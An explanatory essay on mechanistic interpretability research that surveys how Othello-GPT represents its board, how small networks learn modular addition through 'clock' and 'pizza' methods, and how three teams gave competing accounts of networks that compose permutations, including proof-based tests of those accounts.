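*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network, in which it first updates its board and then uses the board to find the legal moves. If this account were complete, the full board should always appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

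Late in the game, Othello-GPT often predicts legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's top predictions were all legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at the earlier layer, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they counted the board as finished once 90% of squares were right, or once just the squares that make each move legal were right.

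One possible explanation is that the network has shortcuts for crowded boards. As a board fills up, an empty square is more and more likely to be a legal move, so the network may only need to know that the square is empty and has certain discs around it. But the network still uses its board. When the researchers edited the board in positions after move 30, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network may use several circuits, or that it makes a rough prediction in its early layers and uses the board to improve it later. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. It is unclear whether the network relies less on the board because it has shortcuts, or learned the shortcuts because it tracks the board poorly.

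Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and they suspect that the network relies on "surface statistics" late in the game. This doesn't fit well with the successful late-game edits by Nanda and colleagues, but Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues changed every layer.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and a single attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read most of the board from single-layer networks. But editing that board did not change the moves as expected. A network can apparently contain a correctly labelled board and make little or no use of it.

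Nobody has fully explained how the larger network computes the board, either. *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, a post based on a bachelor's thesis, describes a set of rules, each covering one square, one direction and a specific number of discs to flip. Other attempts to reverse-engineer this step have also found many separate rules for small parts of the board, though they couldn't rule out a single tidy algorithm working alongside them. If these rules are the whole explanation, Othello-GPT uses a messy method to compute a board that it stores neatly.

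The mine/theirs finding has held up well in later work. *MetaOthello* (2026) covers networks trained on variants of Othello with different rules, including some trained on a mixture of games. Linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in all of these networks, though less accurately in those trained on a mixture.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) revisited the broader claim that such networks learn the board. In addition to discussing the criticisms of probing, they trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and compared the board features the models had learned. The features were very similar, and the researchers could match them across models with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the original experiments, although the models did poorly at predicting two moves ahead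 instead of one. The result bears mostly on whether the models learn the board's layout, and much less on whether they label the discs by colour or by owner.

Even the corrected labels may leave something out. With these labels, a standard set of linear probes can read almost every square correctly, but it has a separate direction for every combination of square and label, so it doesn't reveal what "F5 is mine" and "F6 is mine" have in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and ownership are distinct concepts, and uses probes designed to pick up the structure that these directions share.

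## What method do small networks find for modular addition?

Researchers know far more about how small networks do modular addition than about how Othello-GPT works out its board. Modular addition is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, the numbers run from 0 to *n* − 1, where *n* is the modulus. A person would add the two numbers and subtract *n* if the total is *n* or more, which takes one line of code.

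Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a small transformer (the type of network behind the GPT models) that had learned addition modulo 113. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it would first have to learn the order of the numbers to add and subtract as a person does. It outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest score counts as its choice.

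The network first memorised its training pairs but did worse than random guessing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of those others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had no idea what was happening, but thought he should be able to reverse-engineer such a tiny model. He spent a week and a half studying the weights, and another week or two refining the answer. One clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased.

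### Adding angles on a clock

The waves come from circles. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle:

**E**ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*

The frequency *k* is how many times you go round the circle while counting from 0 to *n*. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, the numbers sit as on an ordinary clock face, each 30° further round than the last. With *k* = 5, each number is 150° further round. The network trained on addition modulo 113 used five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. According to Nanda, the choice of frequencies is basically arbitrary.

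Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network does this with identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It scores each possible answer *c* by how close *c* lies to the resulting point:

score(*c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

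The only hard step is multiplying the values for *a* by the values for *b*. The first step needs only a lookup table with 113 entries, and the last needs only a weighted sum, because cos *wc* and sin *wc* are fixed numbers for each answer.

To add 10 and 3 modulo 12 at frequency 1, we place 10 at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, the point (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point for 1, at 30°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same point as 30°, so the method needs no separate step to check whether the total is 12 or more. The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

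With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.9985, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network uses several frequencies because a number next to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. Only the right answer scores high on every circle, so adding up the scores widens its lead. If the five frequencies above count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

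Nanda and colleagues checked this account. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the error considerably, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

The researchers also used this account to follow training. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network got new pairs right, but the memorised answers still had more influence on its output. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights during training, eventually removed the memorised answers, so the sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs came from a gradual process.

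### Averaging points on a pizza

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the clock and described a second one in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gives the two inputs equal weight. Both put the numbers on circles, but in the second, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, which the clock formula doesn't allow.

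The second method starts by averaging the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

(**E**ₐ + **E**_b)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

This midpoint lies at half the angle we want, or directly opposite. The network therefore doubles the angle, which removes the difference between the two cases, and scores the answers as before:

score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

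Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza, because it uses the inside of the circle and gives each answer a pair of opposite slices.

For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). This point is about 0.26 from the centre, at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1, but with only about a quarter of the clock's signal. Other pairs do better or worse, depending on how far apart they are:

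| Sum modulo 12 | Places apart | Angle of midpoint | Doubled | Clock signal | Pizza signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 195° | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 3 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 5 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | none | none | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In both cases, the method gives every possible answer a score of zero.

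More frequencies can fix this if they move the two numbers away from opposite positions. This doesn't fully work with 12 numbers, because opposite numbers stay opposite at every odd frequency. At even frequencies, numbers six apart share the same place, so 2 and 8 would tie as the answer to 1 + 7. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, because 59 is odd. Numbers 29 apart come closest to being opposite at frequency 1, where their signal is 0.03, but at frequency 2 their signal is 0.999. When Zhong and colleagues cut their pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

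On a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. So someone who knew only about the clock might have thought it fitted this network reasonably well. Removing frequencies would not have exposed the mistake either, because both methods depend on the same circles. Similarly, the edits to Othello-GPT's board worked whether the network stored a disc's colour or its owner.

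It makes sense that the network with constant attention learned the pizza. The clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do. With constant attention, the network can only take weighted sums and set negative numbers to zero. It can't multiply exactly with these operations, but it can easily compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and that is all the pizza needs. When the researchers gradually increased the amount of attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock at a fairly definite point.

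Zhong and colleagues didn't show in general how the neurons double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, complain that earlier work had simply run every possible input through this part of the network and looked at the results. They found that each neuron responds to midpoints around its own preferred angle φ, and raises the scores of answers around 2φ. If θ is the angle of the midpoint, and the neurons' preferred angles cover the circle evenly, their combined effect is close to

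∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ − *wc*) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − *wc*)

where φ runs once around the circle. This is the score the pizza needs. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, as in a school exercise on integration. The account also held up in another 150 networks. In addition, Yip and colleagues found that the networks use a weaker signal at twice each main frequency, which compensates for the pizza's failures on nearly opposite pairs.

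### One method or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same method. They compare this to an algorithm for searching a network, such as a network of roads, which stays the same whichever kind of list a programmer uses to store the places still to visit.

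Their idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result in number theory. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, one can add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. For 10 + 3, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Modulo 4 they are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after wrapping. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so 10 + 3 equals 1 modulo 12.

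Circles can narrow down an answer in the same way. At frequency 4 on a 12-hour clock, each number is 120° further round than the last, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 share a point. At frequency 3, each number is 90° further round, so 1, 5 and 9 share a point. Only 1 is in both groups, so the two circles together identify it.

This doesn't work exactly for a prime such as 113, because no two numbers ever share a place. But McCracken and colleagues point out that numbers can still be close together. On a 12-hour clock at frequency 5, no two numbers share a place either, and they go round in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. If neurons at this frequency indicate that the answer is somewhere around 8, 1 and 6, and neurons at frequency 1 indicate somewhere around 0, 1 and 2, the answer has to be 1. McCracken and colleagues call these neighbourhoods approximate cosets, and the method the approximate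 Chinese Remainder Theorem. The clock and the pizza both fit this description, since each narrows down the answer on several circles and combines the results.

They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and adds up their cosines, so that the right answer scores *m*. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δ*m* if

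*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a margin of a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1), four frequencies are enough for *n* = 113, and 12 are enough for *n* = 1,000,000.

The trained networks are mostly consistent with this. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers, on both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of *n*. They could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves, often without losing accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula than the first. The main exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned table for its inputs, which uses all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies. The researchers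 don't know why adding a layer or a table changes this.

Drawing on number theory, McCracken and colleagues expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. Early results seemed to confirm this, because the networks tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often had only one such frequency alongside several that didn't divide the modulus, and the neurons behaved the same way at both kinds. The hypothesis was wrong, but close enough to lead the researchers to a looser version of the theorem that fit the results.

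Later that year, some of the same researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types and examined what reaches the first layer of neurons (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In networks with normal attention, they found a filled disc, as expected from the pizza method, rather than the clock's circle. They even found a disc in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

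The original comparison is still meaningful. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the start of the calculation, whereas Zhong and colleagues had looked at the final scores, where the two published networks clearly differed. On a scale from 0, where the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between the inputs, to 1, where it doesn't depend on that distance at all, the pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. A network could average the two points first, as the pizza method does, and correct most of the resulting weakness later.

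Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a third arrangement, in networks that receive their two inputs side by side instead of added together. These networks keep both positions, as four numbers per frequency, and their scores hardly depend on the distance between the inputs. The researchers consider the pizza's disc a flattened version of this four-number shape, so they regard all of these networks as one family.

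Whether to count one method or two therefore depends on what we want to predict. The general description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. But we can't predict which sums the network will answer least confidently without knowing whether it has the pizza method's weakness. The general description also leaves out a lot, so it's less impressive that many networks fit it.

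Some networks may not fit this description at all. Only about 34% of the successful one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clean circles in their input tables, and the proportion was lower in deeper transformers. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. McCracken and colleagues argue that these tables show only part of what a network represents, which might explain why they found regular waves more widely in the neurons.

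### Where the frequencies come from

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why training finds circles, using networks with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, just as a sound is a mixture of pure tones. During training the frequencies compete, and each neuron ends up with one, usually a frequency that was strong at the start and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights were already nearly in step. They compare these starting conditions to lottery tickets.

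No single neuron can compute the sum. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that look right at its own frequency, and most of the errors cancel when the network adds up these contributions. In the idealised network that He and colleagues analyse mathematically, two errors remain. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the correct answer, 13, gets the highest score, but 20 (10 + 10) and 6 (3 + 3) each get a boost half as large. These errors come from the pizza method's weakness on inputs that are far apart.

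He and colleagues assumed from the start that waves were the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed first number *a*, the table of correct answers shifts every *b* along by *a* places. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, so early in training each frequency develops almost independently of the others. Let *u* and *v* be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's two sets of input weights, and *y* its strength in the output weights. If the waves are in step, *u* changes at a rate of roughly

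*Cvy* − λ*u*

where *C* is a constant and λ is the amount of weight decay. The equations for *v* and *y* have the same form. Because growth depends on a product, a frequency with a small head start pulls further and further ahead. If all three strengths equal *s*, they grow only when *s* is greater than λ/*C*, and otherwise they shrink to nothing. In the experiments most neurons did fade away, while a few grew and settled on a dominant frequency.

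The method that networks find doesn't seem to depend much on the details of training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules, including one that doesn't use the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the error. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of method, based on waves, but the networks differed in how many neurons they used for it. With a standard rule, the network effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer. When the researchers evened out the size of each neuron's learning signal, it used about 254. Networks that used more neurons coped better when the researchers deleted some, while those that used fewer adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

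Sager and colleagues also report that their networks' scores look like the clock's, not the pizza's. This fits the work of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because Sager's networks receive their two inputs side by side.

### A surprising method made of familiar mathematics

Few people would think to add two numbers using sines and cosines. Nanda told AXRP that the method was "emphatically not obvious in foresight", although he now considers it the obvious way for a neural network to do modular addition. This supports Olah's warning that people are bad at guessing what training will find.

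But people can also come up with this method themselves. Nanda mentioned a DeepMind researcher who had done so independently, and he thought others who engaged with the problem could reasonably do the same. Mathematicians already knew that addition modulo *n* is equivalent to rotating a circle, so someone who thought about what a network can easily compute might have guessed the method.

Work by Wang and colleagues suggests that such predictions could become more systematic. They applied their approach to a second task, XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit, and the frequency they predicted appeared in the trained network. But by then, years of research had shown that waves were worth looking for.

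People who look inside a network can also miss its method because they rely on familiar mathematics. Earlier researchers had trained transformers on modular multiplication and reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so one can label each number by its power. The number 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the labels and gets the fifth power, which is 5, and this matches 12 − 7 = 5. Multiplication is then modular addition of the labels. When Nguyen arranged the numbers by label instead of in their usual order, a clock with a few frequencies appeared.

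## Why did three teams explain the same permutation network differently?

Once researchers understood the clock, they could ask whether networks use something similar for other tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging things. By the end of 2024, two more teams had analyzed the same kind of network, and each explained it differently. All three teams studied the weights and activations closely, so this is a case of bottom-up study going wrong, or at least stopping too early.

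### Rearranging a row of cards

A permutation is a way of rearranging a row of cards, such as swapping the first two or reversing the row. The network receives two permutations of five cards and must output the single permutation equivalent to doing the first and then the second. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. The order matters, unlike in addition. With three cards, swapping the first two and then reversing the row turns ABC into BAC and then CAB, whereas reversing first gives CBA and then BCA.

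As in modular addition, the network receives each input only as a separate symbol. It has one layer of neurons between input and output, with 128 neurons in the first two studies.

To follow the disagreement, you need two ideas from mathematics. The first is a matrix representation, which gives each permutation a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying the grids for two permutations gives the grid for their combination. In the simplest version, each row has a single 1, which marks the card that moves into that place:

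| Permutation | ABC becomes | Rows of the matrix | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC | 010, 100, 001 | −1 |
| Reverse the row | CBA | 001, 010, 100 | −1 |
| Swap, then reverse | CAB | 001, 100, 010 | +1 |

Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives the third. The sign of a permutation is +1 if it amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. Signs multiply in the same way, so they are also a representation, with only one number per permutation. Some representations contain smaller ones. For example, the five-by-five matrices for five cards contain a four-by-four representation called the standard representation. A representation that contains no smaller ones is irreducible, and the permutations of five cards have seven irreducible representations.

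The other idea is a coset. A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining or undoing members always gives another member. With three cards in the row ABC, doing nothing and swapping the first two form a subgroup, because they are the permutations that leave the third card in place. You get a coset by adding the same extra step to every member. If you reverse the row afterwards, the two members give CBA and CAB, the arrangements with C in first place. If you reverse it beforehand, they give CBA and BCA, the arrangements with A in last place. Cosets like these group permutations by where they send a particular card, or by which card they put in a particular place.

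### Does the network multiply matrices?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with every possible answer. The clock is a special case of this method. A rotation can be written as a two-by-two matrix of sines and cosines, and multiplying two such matrices gives the school trigonometry that the clock uses. Each frequency is a different representation.

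For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of a possible answer *c* is

score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr means adding up the numbers on the diagonal. If *c* is right, undoing it puts every card back, and the diagonal contains only 1s. With the five-by-five matrices, the score is the number of cards that return to their places. The right answer scores 5 and a wrong one scores at most 3, because it's impossible for only one card to be out of place.

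The evidence looked strong. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the scores correlated at 0.767 with the formula for the standard representation and 0.509 with the formula for the sign, but not with the formulas for the others. Together, the two formulas explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with an approximation built from these two formulas, its error fell by 70%. The input tables used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a four-by-four matrix. The neurons also fell into groups, with 119 for the standard representation, seven for the sign, and two that never fired.

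They also removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix of the answer, and the error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Removing the parts that matched each input's own matrix made no difference.

However, the answer's matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons. The two inputs' matrices accounted for most of the rest, leaving 12.1% unexplained. The team suspected that this remainder was a side effect of multiplying with neurons that can only add and cut off at zero. The team worked out how the neurons multiply signs, but not how they multiply four-by-four matrices, which is the main step in the team's explanation.

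### Or does it keep track of where cards go?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and also trained networks on six cards. At first they too noticed that the activations matched particular representations. But when they plotted one neuron's input before the cut-off at zero, they saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. They then compared every neuron with every subgroup, which is feasible because the permutations of five cards have only 156 subgroups.

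Their simplest example is a neuron for odd and even permutations. The even ones form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its other coset. The neuron adds the sign of one input to the opposite of the sign of the other, and fires if the total is positive:

| Left input | Right input | Total | Activation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
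| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

If the neuron fires, the answer must be odd, but the answer may also be odd when it doesn't fire, because the cut-off turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in that case. Every network they trained had at least two neurons for the sign.

Other neurons work in much the same way, except that they keep track of cards. Suppose that a neuron checks whether the first card, A, ends up in fifth place. It gives the places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. From one input, it gets the value of the place to which the first permutation sends A. From the other, it subtracts the value of the place from which the second permutation fills fifth place. If the first permutation moves A to second place and the second moves the card there to fifth, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and A does end up fifth. If the second permutation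 fills fifth place from fourth, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron fires and rules out every answer with A in fifth place. Again, it takes another neuron with the signs reversed to catch negative totals. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and together they are enough to identify any permutation. (Many of the networks also used other subgroups, but the principle is the same.)

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. By a lenient measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons responded to cosets, and for most of them the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. When the researchers removed the other neurons from the five-card networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 and fell to 99% and 98% in the remaining two. This is a weak test, because it removes only about one neuron from each network. The result is more convincing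 with a stricter cut-off, which removed 24 of the 128 neurons in a typical network. At least three quarters of the networks still got every answer right.

They also replaced the neurons' cut-off at zero with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2. This should help if the cut-off loses useful information, and the average error fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The team called this "a very strange property" that the matrix explanation doesn't predict. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the permutation's sign, where each matrix is a single number.

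### Evidence that fits both explanations

If the network doesn't multiply matrices, why did its scores correlate so well with the matrix formula? Stander and colleagues argue that counting cosets gives similar scores. Suppose the correct answer turns ABCDE into BACDE and the network is considering BADCE. The two arrangements agree about A, B and E, so they share three of the cosets that record where a card goes. The matrix formula also gives 3, because undoing BADCE after reaching BACDE puts those three cards back. In this case the two explanations predict exactly the same number for every possible answer. (The standard representation always gives one less, which makes no difference to a correlation.)

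The first team's interventions have a similar problem. They removed activity that matched the standard matrix, but neurons that track cards produce activity in the same directions, so removing it would ruin the network's performance whichever explanation is correct.

Stander's team had chosen their interventions to test the coset explanation. But in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on networks that had learned addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole set and zero on its own, so these networks can't be using cosets. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

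| Change to the network | Five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the cut-off with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

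Every change pushes accuracy in the same direction in both columns. The absolute value also reduced the error on addition, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple identity:

max(0, *x*) = (*x* + |*x*|)/2

In their account of the network, the *x*/2 terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are added, so only the |*x*|/2 terms matter. Replacing the cut-off with the absolute value then roughly doubles all the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The same identity shows why reversing both signs does no harm, and neither result depends on cosets.

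These interventions could have refuted the coset explanation but didn't. They still provide little evidence for it, because they would have given much the same results if it had been false.

### A tetrahedron in the weights

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. For example, the weights of a network trained on four cards contain four points in three-dimensional space, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each corner corresponds to a card, and each permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. With five cards, there are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

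This explains what the earlier teams saw. Each rotation or reflection can be described by a matrix, so a neuron that measures the position of a corner will match a matrix representation. The corner's new position depends only on where its card goes, so the neuron also responds to cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse. If a neuron's response to one input matches a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, it must come from a set of points like this.

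The network needs one neuron for every pair of points, or several that do the same job, which makes at least 25 for five cards. All of these neurons measure the points along the same direction, so each point has a single height *h*. To see how this picks out the right answer, take a possible answer and strip out the two input permutations, one from each side. Call what remains *d*. It leaves every card in place if the answer is right, and moves some cards if it is wrong. For the standard representation, the score works out as

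score = constant − Σ max(0, *h*ᵢ − *h*_{*d*(*i*)})

where *d*(*i*) is the place to which *d* moves card *i*. In other words, the network subtracts a penalty for every drop in height. Suppose the heights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If *d* swaps the first two cards, one of them drops by 1, and the penalty is 1. If *d* reverses all five, the first drops by 4 and the second by 2, for a penalty of 6. Since *d* only shuffles the same five heights, it can't raise some cards without lowering others. As long as the heights are all different, the right answer is therefore the only one with no penalty.

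The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are heights of this kind. Under the coset explanation, a neuron's total should be zero when a card lands in a certain place, but many sets of values would achieve that, and some would work badly. The explanation also doesn't cover how the values in one neuron should relate to those in another. With a shared set of heights, the errors of the 25 neurons combine so that the right answer wins by the same margin on every question.

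The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first study. The permutations of five cards have two irreducible representations with four-by-four matrices, and networks learned the standard one much more often, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected the choice to be arbitrary. The standard representation needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, whereas the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

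Wu and colleagues found the points by running a standard clustering method on the weights. But they guessed how each neuron's output weights relate to its input weights, by analogy with modular addition, and then checked that the guess was right.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of this picture in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They showed that, for a simplified version of the network, training almost always makes each neuron settle on one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if that is different). The result holds for any finite group (a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone), including permutations and modular addition. They also proved that each neuron uses a single direction on each side of its matrices and that its output weights match the product of its input weights, as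 Wu and colleagues had observed in trained networks. Stander and colleagues couldn't explain why their coset neurons always matched just one representation when most subgroups involve several, and the theorem is relevant to that question.

The theorem doesn't show that the points themselves must form. It is also about networks that square their inputs instead of cutting them off at zero, see every possible question in training, and start with very small outputs. Squaring makes multiplication easy, because (*u* + *v*)² contains the term 2*uv*, so these networks don't face quite the same problem as the ones the three teams studied. The theorem also doesn't predict which representation a particular neuron will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out only afterward which representations training has selected.

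### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues borrowed a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can test an explanation of a network regardless of how researchers arrived at it.

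For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the ideal network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead, given the differences between their weights.
4. Count the questions on which some of the lead must remain.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network. If the differences between the real network and the ideal one can reduce that lead by at most 7 points, the real network must get the question right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer, although the network may still give one. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the calculation always allows for the gap between the two networks.

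If the explanation in terms of points is correct, step 2 requires running the ideal network only once, because the lead is the same on every question. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check all 14,400 questions. The advantage should grow with the number of permutations, because the work for the proof grows with the square of that number, while the work for checking every question grows with the cube.

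Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five cards, and checking every question showed that they were essentially perfect. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers looked at these failures, they found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, the neurons didn't all measure height along the same direction, and these networks tended to have larger weights and higher error. Others lacked the neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

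All 100 networks fitted the two earlier teams' descriptions of individual neurons. The researchers didn't understand half of the networks, and they noticed this only because the proofs failed.

The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't show that the explanation is false, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn a rival team's informal account into a proof, and they admit that some of the proof's assumptions may be too pessimistic. The coset account had also left out a set of constants that the network adds to its scores. To be fair to it, they trained new networks without these constants, but still got no guarantee.

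A bad result from an intervention can refute an explanation, but a good result may fit several. Proofs are better for supporting an explanation, because a strong guarantee is good evidence for it, while a weak one may only mean that someone wrote a poor proof. Correlations are weaker evidence than either interventions or proofs, for the same reason that probe scores are.

For most real networks, researchers have to rely on correlations and interventions instead of proofs. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, and many inputs have no agreed right answer. A proof also has to allow for the worst case in every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, and Gross and colleagues found that these allowances compound. Even in a network with a single layer of neurons, they were sometimes large enough to eliminate the guarantee.

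The choice of interventions therefore matters, but as with Othello-GPT, it is hard to design one that distinguishes two explanations before anyone has thought of the second. Stander and colleagues knew of one alternative, the matrix explanation, and pointed out that it didn't predict the effect of the absolute value. A third explanation, which nobody had proposed yet, did predict it.

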